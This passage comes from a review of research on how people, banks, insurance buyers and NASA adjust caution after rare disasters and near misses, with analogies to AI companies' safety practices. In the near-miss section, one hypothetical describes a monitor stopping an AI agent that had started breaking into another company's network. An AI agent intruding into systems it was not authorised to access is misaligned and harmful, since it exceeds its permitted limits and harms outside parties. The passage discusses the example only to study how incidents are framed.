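Barron and Yechiam surveyed students in the summer of 2002, near the end of a 700-day period in which suicide bombers had struck on 71 days. They asked 42 students how likely an attack was on different kinds of day, and another 43 how cautious they had been. The "bad event" in the table is an attack that killed people the day before. According to press records, an attack was almost twice as likely on the day after another attack, though the difference was only marginally significant. The students' caution was therefore a better guide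 to the danger than their stated beliefs, but they were recalling their behaviour, which nobody had observed.

Herring's chart uses a single line for what decision-makers believe, and he assumes that their lending follows it. These results suggest that belief and conduct need separate lines. An AI company could tighten its safeguards after an incident while its researchers gave lower probabilities of another one, and both groups could be sincere.

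People's probability estimates and their choices are still connected. In the experiment with 40 students, those who gave higher estimates took the gamble less often (a correlation of −0.48). The tendency for estimates and choices to move in opposite directions after a loss was weak in individuals: only 11 of the 40 showed it, and five showed the reverse. A person's stated probability may be a fair guide to whether they are more cautious than a colleague, but not to how cautious they are.

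Szollosi, Liang, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2019) doubt that people are being inconsistent when they overestimate rare events but underweight them in their choices. In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, they found that people's choices fit their beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong. Most participants thought they could detect patterns in a random sequence. Someone who thinks they can predict when a loss will come can believe that losses are common and still gamble in the rounds that seem safe. A company could make the same mistake if it thought AI accidents were likely but trusted itself to notice the warning signs first.

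### A reaction that comes in waves

The theories of overreaction in the previous section all predict that fear is at or near its highest just after a disaster. In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) predicted a different pattern, which they call the wavy recency effect, and found it in published data.

*Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) describes data from 128 people who each made 100 choices and saw the results of both options every time. In the version with a rare disaster, they could take zero points for certain or accept a gamble that usually paid 1 point but had a 10% chance of losing 10. People were most cautious 11 to 16 rounds after a loss, not in the next round, and boldest about three rounds after it.

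Plonsky and colleagues propose that people look for earlier moments that resemble the present one and repeat what worked then. Suppose someone at round 64 compares the last three outcomes with every earlier run of three. If all three were small wins, about 44 earlier moments will match, and the rare loss will probably have followed some of them. If one of the three was a loss, fewer than five will match. A sample that small will probably contain no loss, and the gamble has about a 60% chance of looking profitable, compared with just under 50% when there are 44 matches. A recent loss therefore leads people to draw on less of their experience, which makes them more likely to underestimate the danger.

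Searching for matches works poorly in a random game but well where events follow patterns. Plonsky and colleagues show that it works better than relying on the most recent results in many changing environments.

Researchers disagree about how general the wave is. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) found that rare losses produce it only when people also see what the option they turned down would have paid. An organisation that suspends a risky project usually doesn't learn what would have happened if it had carried on, so the wave may not apply to it. *Choice rates are independent from perceived patterns (when patterns are not obvious)*, a reply to a critique by Plonsky and Teodorescu, reported no significant wave in its own data. It did find that people followed the latest outcome, but this explained little about how often each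 person took the risk overall.

Earlier studies disagree about whether people who have just had a rare good outcome are more likely to repeat the choice or avoid it. Yang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience*, have assembled 3 million choices by 8,000 people from 139 studies to work out how the direction and strength of the reaction change over time. For now, these experiments don't support the idea that caution rises after an accident and then fades on a fixed schedule. Fifteen rounds of a computer game also can't be converted into months at a company.

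### Near misses

Participants in these games either lose or don't. Outside the laboratory, many dangerous events end without harm, and people have to decide what those events mean.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, but they did not necessarily estimate a lower probability of failure.

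Near misses can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur became less careful, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts were also less protective after near misses.

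Dillon and Tinsley (2015) looked for the reason in later experiments, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. They told participants about a hurricane threat and, in some cases, about an earlier storm that had nearly hit. Participants who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard about no near miss or about one with some visible harm. They had the same general appetite for risk as the others but were more optimistic.

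Real evacuations offer some evidence against a strong effect. In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran followed later that year. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, which found that the needless evacuation for Bertha played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran.

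Whether people are wrong to relax after a near miss depends on what they knew before. The risk of a disaster is the rate at which dangerous situations arise multiplied by the chance that one of them ends badly. A near miss is evidence that such situations arise, which should raise the estimated rate, and that they can end harmlessly, which should lower the estimated chance of a bad ending. For example, a Bayesian assessor might start with a rate of 1/10 a year and, having no idea how dangerous situations end, a 1/2 chance of a bad ending. The estimated risk is then 5% a year. After a near miss in the first year, the estimated rate rises to 2/11 and the chance of a bad ending falls to 1/3, so the estimated risk rises to about 6%.

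If the assessor already knew the rate from long records, as with hurricanes, only the second number would change, and the risk would fall to 3.3%. Relaxing would be reasonable unless the assessor knew that the escape was pure luck. AI is more like the first case, where the rate is not well known, so a near miss with an AI system should usually cause more concern.

If a monitor stops an AI agent that has started to break into another company's network, an internal report could accurately frame the near miss either as a safeguard that worked or as a model that tried to break in. The experiments suggest that readers of the first version would feel safer and take more risks afterwards, even if both versions contained the same facts.

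### Errors by machines

People may react differently to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, such as predicting how well business students would do from their applications. Each participant had to tie the bonus to the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human, who was the participant or someone else. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were. The model was more accurate than the humans, but participants who had seen it forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

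This is a clear laboratory case of overcorrection. Seeing the model's errors made participants avoid it, even though they had evidence that it was the better forecaster.

Later studies narrowed the finding. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two results could both hold if people start out trusting machines and lose that trust when they see a mistake. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. It did not find a general preference for human advice, but after bad advice people reduced their reliance on the automated adviser more sharply than on the human one.

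In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested how long a loss of trust lasts, using a game in which people bet on an AI system's answers. A few confident but wrong answers were enough to reduce trust, which then recovered very slowly. The slow recovery fits the idea that fear fades with memory better than it fits diagnostic expectations, which predict that the distortion ends once the surprise is over.

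Judging machines' errors more harshly than people's can be sensible. A person may make an error because they are tired or distracted, but a fault in a program may be present in every copy and recur under the same conditions. If an AI model has millions of users, one strange failure can be evidence of a fault that could affect any of them. This doesn't justify the harsher judgments of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, who had seen enough forecasts to compare the overall records.

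Distrusting a forecast is also different from fearing a catastrophe. Someone who stops using a chatbot after a wrong answer has lowered their opinion of its competence, and may worry less about what it could do if it got out of control. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People seem to want some control after an error, and an organisation could give them that without making the system safer.

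### When threats become rare

Disaster myopia implies that people worry less as bad events become rarer. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found a way people can stay just as worried. They showed participants a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 6%, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to be consistent.

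As threatening faces became rare, participants likewise began to judge neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones.

Levari and colleagues' participants judged a continuous series of cases, while the students with the buttons in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment were waiting for an event that might never appear. An AI company has people in both positions. An employee who reviews flagged conversations all day may start flagging milder ones as the bad ones disappear, while an executive who hears only about serious incidents may stop expecting any.

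If reviewers count milder cases as AI incidents when serious ones become rare, the number of reported incidents can stay level while the danger falls. To detect this, a company could have its reviewers judge the same set of old cases every few months and check whether their verdicts change.

### From individuals to organisations

Nearly everyone in these experiments decided alone, and many were students. The gambling studies define a rare event as one with a probability of 20% or less, but a 20% annual risk of catastrophe would be enormous. The stakes in these studies were also tiny, and Barron and Yechiam's participants left with about $5. The introduction to *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* notes that researchers have generally studied rare outcomes and extreme outcomes separately, although some events, such as plane crashes, are both.

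Organisations can correct misjudgements in ways that these participants could not. Written records can describe accidents that current employees are too young to remember, which should weaken the effect of small samples and short memories. A safety team's job includes thinking about events that nobody has seen, and a rule can require a safeguard regardless of how managers feel that year. But a company's records contain only what it noticed and chose to write down, and managers who share the same false confidence can cut the team or rewrite the rule. None of these experiments tested people who had records, colleagues and rules over years without a disaster.

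Dillon raises a related problem that her research had not addressed. If some members of a group have lived through a near miss that made them feel safe, and others through one that frightened them, nobody knows which experience will influence the group's decision more.

The probabilities also stayed the same in most of these games. Erev points to an unsolved puzzle: people in stable settings behave as though the odds might be changing and look for patterns that aren't there, yet they respond too little in experiments where conditions really do change. Conditions in AI do change, so an organisation's main error could be reacting too little to a new model, whether or not the last accident was recent.

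## Records of banks, investors and insured households

Banks have the records, colleagues and rules that the participants in those experiments lacked, and they report their accounts to regulators every year. Economists can use these reports, and similar records of investors and insurance buyers, to check whether people relax as the last disaster recedes and whether they stay frightened for too long after a new one. But nobody knows the true probability of a disaster, and banks can lend more in some years than in others for reasons unrelated to how much danger they see.

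### Lending as the last bust recedes

Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, proposed that a bank gradually loses its ability to recognise bad loans. Loan officers learn most from watching their own loans fail. As the years pass, some of those who saw the last bust leave or get promoted, others fall out of practice, and the bank hires people who have never seen one. The bank's internal checks also weaken, because it judges loan officers largely by how many of their loans go wrong, and in good years very few do.

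Berger and Udell tested whether US banks' commercial and industrial lending grew faster the longer ago their last bust was, using 203,243 annual observations from 1980 to 2000. They dated each bank's last bust to the year, among the current one and the previous ten, when its reserves against bad loans were largest relative to its lending. They controlled for the bank's profits, capital and size and for the state of the economy. In one version of the calculation, each extra year since the bust added 0.53 percentage points to the annual growth of these loans. Five years after a bust, that comes to 2.65 points, which is large compared with the average growth rate of 6.52%. The effect appeared in both decades and among banks of every size.

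The result also held when Berger and Udell controlled for everything that affected all banks in the same year, such as a recession or a cut in interest rates. In effect, they compared banks that faced the same national economy but had their last busts at different times, so an industry-wide change in mood could not have produced the result.

Faster lending is still not a direct sign of disaster myopia. A loan officer who has lost the skill of spotting weak borrowers might still have an accurate idea of how likely a crisis is. The method of dating busts also gives every bank a "last bust", even if its worst year was mild. And a bank that has just had heavy losses may lend cautiously until it has rebuilt its capital, then lend faster, even though its staff remember the losses. Adjusting for capital should remove some of that effect, but perhaps not all of it.

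In data on 2.3 million individual loans, the smallest banks (those with assets under $100 million) reduced the extra interest they charged above the government's rate by about 0.05 percentage points for each year since the last bust. Banks with assets over $1 billion barely changed it.

Berger and Udell also examined how about 60 large banks described their credit standards in surveys by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, between 1990 and 2000. Senior managers did not report easing standards as the last bust receded, even though large banks' lending grew faster. They may not have noticed any easing by their loan officers, or they may have been trying to offset it. Research on an earlier version of the survey suggested that banks may also have been reluctant to admit to their regulators that standards had slipped. If safety reviewers at an AI company became more lenient in the same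 way, a questionnaire sent to its executives might not detect it.

### The years before 2007

In *The 2007-2008 financial crisis*, Cornand and Gimet (2011) tested explicitly for disaster myopia, using data on 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. They measured risk by dividing each bank's liquid assets by its liabilities other than short-term funding. They took a high ratio as a sign that a bank had little long-term funding and would be in trouble if its short-term lenders withdrew their money.

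By this measure, risk rose from the middle of the decade until 2007 and fell over the next two years. Banks took more risk when stock markets were calm, economies were growing and house prices were rising. Between 58% and 82% of a bank's risk in one year carried over to the next, depending on the version of the calculation. Cornand and Gimet concluded that the crisis showed disaster myopia.

The evidence fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. A bank's balance sheet changes slowly, so its risk would be similar from one year to the next even if its managers judged the danger perfectly. The ratio also rises when a bank holds more liquid assets, which would normally make it safer. The data cover a single boom and crash and don't record what bankers believed. A bank whose managers foresaw the crisis and expected a government rescue could have had the same balance sheet as one whose managers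 didn't foresee it.

### Flood insurance

Homeowners provide better evidence of fading caution. Ordinary home insurance in the United States does not cover floods, so the federal government has run a separate programme since 1968. Its premiums depend on flood maps and historical records and do not change after a new flood. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy a policy.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of flood insurance policies per person in communities across the United States from 1990 to 2007. During that time, 92% of the counties in the sample had at least one flood that the president declared a disaster. Relative to other communities in the same state and year, the number of policies per person in flooded communities was 8% higher in the year of the flood than in the year before it, and 9% higher the year after. The difference then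 declined steadily and was no longer statistically detectable after nine years.

Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023) later found the same pattern in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, but the effect faded sooner. They looked at places where flood insurance is voluntary. The share of households with insurance rose by 7% in the year after a flood disaster, and the effect was gone after five years. The increase was substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before.

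A Bayesian who remembered the whole record should not have behaved like this. Suppose two towns have each had five floods in 50 years, and people in both put the annual chance at 10%. In the 51st year, only one town floods. Its residents should now estimate 6/51, or 11.8%, and residents of the other town 5/51, or 9.8%. After nine more dry years, the estimates should be 10% and 8.3%. The flooded town's estimate is then back to its old level but still 20% above the other town's, and it will stay 20% above for as long as both remain dry. Gallagher compared flooded communities with others in the same year, so the gap should not have closed so soon if nobody forgot.

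Gallagher ran a fuller version of this test, using each county's floods since 1958. A Bayesian with the complete record would have reacted less to a new flood than homeowners did, and the reaction would have faded more slowly. Gallagher's simulations fitted homeowners' behavior best when old floods counted for less than recent ones.

This is recency weighting, and there is little sign that the danger changed enough to justify it. The government has redrawn very few of its flood maps since the early 1980s, and Gallagher found no sign that one year's flood made another more likely the next year. If the risk was constant, homeowners were in the situation Herring drew, in which the estimate moves while the true probability stays the same. But people don't discount the past in every setting. Gallagher cites a 2004 study by Lucas Davis of how people reacted to a cluster of cancer cases, in which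 a model of Bayesian learning with full memory fitted the data.

Insurance may fall back after a flood because people move and newcomers don't know about earlier floods, rather than because homeowners forget. Gallagher found that a model in which residents forget nothing, but know only about floods since they arrived, could also match the data if people moved at the average rate of 5.5% a year. Insurance fell back faster after a flood in communities with growing populations, which supports this explanation. But if residents of counties with high migration knew less history, insurance there should also have risen more right after a flood, and it did not.

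It is also unclear whether Berger and Udell's loan officers become less cautious because new people join or because those who remember the last crisis stop worrying about it. The remedy depends on the cause. An AI company that doubled its staff between two incidents could have many employees who never saw the first one, even if everyone who did see it remembered it clearly. Training and written records would help those newcomers, but would do less for people who know about the old incident and no longer worry about it.

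Gallagher found that when a flood hit part of a television market, the area served by the same local stations, insurance also rose by about 3% in the communities there that had stayed dry. The rise did not depend on a community's distance from the flood or on whether it had a similar flood history. Local stations in markets with a flood ran more than three times as many stories about flooding as stations elsewhere. People seem to have responded to how much they heard about floods rather than to how much a particular flood revealed about their own risk.

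These buyers seem to have overcorrected, but they may not have ended up with too much insurance. Most economists who study the subject think too few households insure against floods, so some of these buyers probably moved closer to the right decision for a poor reason. Similarly, after a widely reported AI accident, companies whose models had nothing in common with the one that failed might tighten their safeguards. Whether that was excessive would depend on how strict the safeguards had been before.

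### Banks after 2008

The flood records are good evidence that caution fades, but not that it had risen too far. To show that, researchers need to compare people's fears with what happened next. Falato and Xiao did this for US banks, using the survey behind their model of over-extrapolation.

Once a year, the Federal Reserve asks loan officers whether they expect their bank's loans to perform better, worse or about the same over the next year. The survey covers up to 80 large US banks and 24 branches and agencies of foreign ones. Falato and Xiao matched the answers from 2005 to 2020 with the share of each bank's loans that later went bad. A bank was too pessimistic if it expected its loans to get worse and they improved.

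The banks' errors were predictable, whereas a Bayesian's errors would not be. Banks that had been too pessimistic one year tended to be too pessimistic in the next two years as well. The link was moderate (0.23 for errors one year apart and 0.15 for errors two years apart) and disappeared by the third year.

From 2010, more banks saw their loans improve than get worse, but until 2014 more banks expected their loans to get worse than to improve. On average, their forecasts remained too pessimistic until 2018. Lending growth took about seven years to return to its pre-crisis rate.

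Some of this pessimism may come from the scoring. Falato and Xiao counted any fall in the rate of bad loans as an improvement, so a bank that expected little change scored as too pessimistic if its loans did slightly better. Banks also had to assume that the economy would grow as forecasters expected. If it grew faster, a sound answer could still be marked wrong. The tests of whether errors persist exclude surprises that affected all banks in the same year, but the average pessimism between 2009 and 2018 is not adjusted for them. However, the scoring can't explain why more banks expected deterioration than improvement for so long.

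Pessimism was also associated with less lending. Between 2010 and 2020, if a bank had been one step too pessimistic, for example by expecting no change when its loans improved, its lending relative to its pre-crisis level was about 21% lower two years later than it otherwise would have been (a coefficient of 0.239 on a logarithmic scale). Falato and Xiao found no significant effect after one year or three, which is a little odd if fear was directly reducing lending.

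These results support only part of Herring's account of overcorrection. They are evidence that pessimism outlasted the danger, but they don't show sudden panic at the start. In Falato and Xiao's simulations, lending by banks with distorted beliefs at first fell slightly less than lending by rational banks, and the main difference was how long lending took to recover.

### Investors' fear of a crash

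In *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2020) tracked how investors' beliefs changed as the pandemic brought down US share prices. They had been surveying clients of Vanguard, a large US investment company, every two months since 2017. A regular survey went out on February 11, 2020, when prices were almost at their peak. They ran an extra survey on March 11, after prices had fallen about 20%, and a third followed in April, when prices had partly recovered. Each of these three surveys had around 2,000 responses.

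| Average belief | February 2020 | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that shares fall by more than 30% within a year | 4.5% | 8% |
| Chance that the economy shrinks by more than 3% a year over three years | 5% | 8.5% |
| Economic growth per year over the next three years | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Economic growth per year over the next ten years | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Share returns per year over the next ten years | 6.9% | 7.2% |

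Investors' perceived chance of another severe fall rose from 4.5% to 8%, while their expectations for the next decade improved slightly. They thought the next year had become more dangerous, and a pandemic was a good reason to think so. Share prices continued to drop after the March survey and reached a low 34% below their peak. Giglio and colleagues take no position on whether the investors' reaction was rational, and the rise in perceived risk is not by itself evidence of overcorrection.

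The average also hides large differences among investors. The spread of forecasts for the next year's returns almost doubled and stayed wide in April, even though the market had recovered much of its loss. The investors who had been most optimistic in February lowered their expectations most and sold the most shares. About half of those who had expected a loss became more optimistic. Some of this would happen in any repeated survey, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. If AI researchers reacted to an accident in this way, a survey that reported only the average would not show that some had become less worried.

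A longer series of surveys offers stronger evidence of bias. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016) analyzes 26 years of US investors' estimates of the chance of a severe one-day crash. The estimates rose after market falls and when the financial press drew attention to bad news. They also rose after rare disasters unrelated to the stock market, which is hard to explain as rational learning.

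But the investors estimated the chance of a crash to be much higher than its historical frequency, which fits poorly with the idea that people treat rare disasters as impossible after a long calm. They resemble the students in Barron and Yechiam's experiment, who overestimated the chance of a loss and took the gamble anyway.

### Whether experience lasts

Some organisations may stay cautious. *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?* (Bouwman and Malmendier, 2015) found that banks that had lived through hard times were more careful afterwards. But *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) found that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also tended to do badly in the one that began in 2007. Banks that relied more on short-term funding, borrowed more and grew faster were more likely to suffer in both crises. The pattern was not explained by banks having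 the same chief executive both times.

The two findings are compatible. Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared banks with one another, so a bank could have become more careful after 1998 and still been riskier than most of its rivals a decade later. Its way of doing business may have mattered more than anything it learned. To find out whether an AI company learned from an accident, researchers would need to compare its later conduct with both its earlier conduct and its competitors' conduct.

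### Separating belief from incentive

Lenders who seem to have forgotten a danger may only be responding to competition, bonuses or the hope of a rescue. Flood insurance helps separate forgetting from such incentives because homeowners don't compete with rivals or earn bonuses for optimism, and the price of the insurance stays the same. However, federal rules require some people who receive disaster aid to buy flood insurance. That could explain part of the rise in purchases in communities that flooded, but not the rise in dry communities that shared a television market with them. The rise in those dry communities is the clearest case in these records of beliefs, or at least attention, changing what people do.

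Price competition is harder to rule out for banks. If it were the main reason lending grew with time since the last bust, the gap between banks' loan rates and the government's rate should have narrowed. Berger and Udell found that it did at small banks but barely at large ones, so competition may explain more of the lending growth at small banks. They also controlled for effects common to all banks in a given year, which would include a nationwide increase in competition.

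Big banks should be the most tempted to take risks in the hope of a rescue, because governments are more likely to save them. Cornand and Gimet found that smaller banks took more risk, but they measured size by net income, so their "small" banks include large ones that were making little money. The effect Berger and Udell found also appeared at banks with less than $100 million in assets, which could hardly have counted on a government rescue if they failed alone. These banks might have expected gentler treatment if many banks got into trouble together, which Berger and Udell mention as one reason banks may choose to take the same risks as their competitors.

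Besides fear, the main explanation for reduced lending after a crisis is a shortage of capital. A bank that has lost much of its capital may have to cut lending even if its managers think the danger is over. Falato and Xiao's estimate of the effect of pessimism on lending barely changed when they allowed for each bank's capital, its cash or the demand for loans. Stronger evidence is that banks that had been too pessimistic about home loans later made fewer of them, while pessimism about other kinds of loan had no clear effect on home lending. The same pattern held for business and commercial property loans, but not for consumer loans. A shortage of capital affects the whole bank, so it would not by itself produce this pattern.

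A shortage of capital probably still explains part of the slump in lending. In Falato and Xiao's simulations, lending growth took three years to recover even when banks had rational beliefs, because they needed time to rebuild their capital. With distorted beliefs, it took seven years, as it did in reality. The simulations depend on many assumptions, but they suggest that both the capital shortage and distorted beliefs slowed the recovery.

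People can also change their behaviour after a disaster for reasons other than a change in their beliefs or finances. In *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026) studied Italian households that felt the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake but suffered no damage. They compared these households with others at a similar distance from the epicentre that had felt nothing. This was possible because the shaking spread unevenly through the ground. The households that felt the earthquake gave more impatient answers to survey questions afterwards, and those with enough savings raised their everyday spending by 11%. A shortage of money can also make people seem impatient, but it would have reduced their spending. The households did not buy more disaster insurance, so they had probably not raised their estimate of the risk. Molnar and colleagues attribute the change to stress.

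None of these studies tests the effect of short-term bonuses. Cornand and Gimet repeat Herring's list of pressures that encouraged disaster myopia before 2007, including bonuses tied to current revenue, frequent job changes among risk-takers, and competition that drove out anyone who was not myopic. In the case of competition, belief and incentive are difficult to separate even in principle. Suppose that half the lenders in a market remember the last crisis and charge for the risk of another, and the rest have stopped thinking about it and charge less. The cautious lenders lose customers every year that the crisis does not come, and some of them close or lose their jobs, so the average lender becomes more complacent even though nobody has changed their mind.

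## Safety records of organisations between accidents

NASA lost two space shuttles 17 years apart. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Investigators examined NASA's budgets, staffing and internal warnings both times, so we can follow one organisation's precautions through the long period between accidents. Competition explains less here than it does for banks, because NASA stopped launching private satellites after 1986 and had no such customers to lose to a less careful rival.

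### Fine-tuning before Challenger

Starbuck and Milliken (1988) attribute the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to what they call fine-tuning. Each success makes people more confident of the next one, and they get used to conditions that once worried them. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system in response. These adjustments make success less likely and continue until something serious breaks.

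In 1986, a joint failed in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in these joints on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), a presidential inquiry, the Rogers Commission, found that neither NASA nor the manufacturer had tested the joint well enough to learn why it was malfunctioning, and that managers at both came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. By the time of the launch, NASA was asking the manufacturer to prove that flying was unsafe, when it should have been asking for proof that it was safe.

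NASA therefore had many warnings, unlike a bank that has not seen a default in decades. But the damaged seals had never destroyed a shuttle, and people took the successful flights as evidence of safety, much as participants in the near-miss experiments did.

A successful shuttle flight is weak evidence about whether removing a safety check was a mistake. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that the removal doubled the chance of losing a shuttle from 1% to 2% per flight or made no difference. The next flight will almost certainly succeed either way. Even 25 successes in a row should raise their confidence that the removal was harmless only from 50% to 56%, because such a run has a 78% chance at the lower risk and a 60% chance at the higher one. The engineers may have removed several more checks by then.

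### From Challenger to Columbia

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the booster joint that had failed. It moved control of the programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to its headquarters, where it also set up a safety office. In early 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set a goal of saving 3% to 5% of the Shuttle budget each year for five years. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA was responding to a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission, for example by adding so many layers of inspection that the safety programme had become bloated.

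NASA cut the Shuttle's operating costs by 21% between 1991 and 1994. An outside review found that most of the savings came from efficiencies that did little to reduce what the programme could do, but the cuts continued for years afterwards.

| People working on the Shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, including contractors | 30,091 | 17,462 | 42% |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | 55% |
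| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 | 90% |

The programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole.

In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended freezing the design and reducing the safety organisation "without reducing safety". NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, answered that the assumption that the Shuttle was mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". The following year NASA returned control of the programme to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who headed the programme at headquarters, had argued that this would restore the flawed structure from before Challenger, and he resigned when he lost the argument.

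NASA handed much of the Shuttle's operation to a private contractor. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this eliminated tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and left less experienced engineers overseeing the contractor's work.

NASA had never really granted its safety office independence, so that independence could not erode in the same way. The Rogers Commission had asked for an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. The office NASA created lacked that authority, and safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, and reviews in 1999 and 2002 again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. So NASA may have added too many inspections after Challenger while leaving the most important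 reform unfinished.

NASA began to regain its caution before the next disaster. After two close calls on a single flight in July 1999, it had a Shuttle Independent Assessment Team review the programme. The team's first recommendation was to provide enough staff and resources to stop the erosion of critical safety processes, and it also warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". In 2000 NASA stopped cutting its workforce and began hiring again. It then planned to spend $1.84 billion over five years on Shuttle upgrades, but cut the plan by a third a year later, mainly because operating costs had risen.

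### Forgetting or budget pressure

There is good evidence that some people at NASA had become too confident. In September 2001 a senior official testified that the risk of flying the shuttle had fallen by more than a factor of five. In 2002 the shuttle Atlantis shed a piece of foam insulation during launch, as Columbia did the next year with fatal results. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, points out that NASA barely investigated because the Atlantis mission had succeeded.

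But NASA's leaders had written warnings of the danger, whereas flood insurance buyers may not have known about old floods. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported estimates that 1% to 3% of shuttle flights would end in disaster. It calculated that a 2% rate would mean an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. In 1990 a White House committee warned that NASA would probably lose another shuttle within several years.

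NASA was also short of money, because the Cold War had ended and the White House and Congress did not want to spend more on space. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the International Space Station had to come out of the budget for human space flight, and the Shuttle was the only other large programme in it. NASA could have cut safety staff for this reason alone, without anyone changing their estimate of the risk. The claim that the Shuttle was mature may have been a sincere mistake, a convenient justification or both. The evidence that precautions declined is much stronger than the evidence that disaster myopia caused the decline.

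### Lessons from failed launches

One agency with two disasters can't show how organisations usually behave. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covers more than 4,600 orbital launches by companies and governments in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Madsen and Desai estimated how an organisation's earlier successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail, and found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They used how strongly old launches still predicted new results to infer how much knowledge an organisation had kept. By this measure, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% from a success.

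If knowledge kept fading at those rates, an organisation would lose half of what it learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what it learned from a success in about eight months. After 17 years, the time between NASA's two shuttle losses, it would retain only 14% of what it learned from a failure.

These results may be partly an artefact of the statistical method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the standard method in this field finds learning even in random data, and it lists Madsen and Desai among the method's users. The method predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Between one failure and the next, the count of failures stays the same while the count of successes rises, and the stretch always ends in a failure. A high count of successes therefore seems to make failure more likely, and past failures then appear to have the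 opposite effect. This pattern looks just like complacency after success and care after failure.

In one set of 1,000 random outcomes, each with a 1% chance of failure, every earlier failure seemed to lower the chance of another by three percentage points, a statistically significant effect. Most of 1,000 data sets generated this way showed a significant effect of this kind. A sounder test of how the outcome of a liver transplant affected the next few operations found little sign that surgeons learned from failure.

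Launch organisations may still have learned from their failures. The critique did not reanalyse the launch data, and it allows that extra controls or changes to the standard method can reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai made one such change by giving older launches less weight. Surgeons may also differ from rocket builders, who can spend months investigating one failure. Still, the 89% and 34% figures are too uncertain to predict how long an AI company would remember an accident.

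### Swings in the drug industry

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, looked for evidence that organisations turn towards safety after a serious error and later turn away from it. They built their theory from the histories of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents, then tested it on every company that introduced a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2004.

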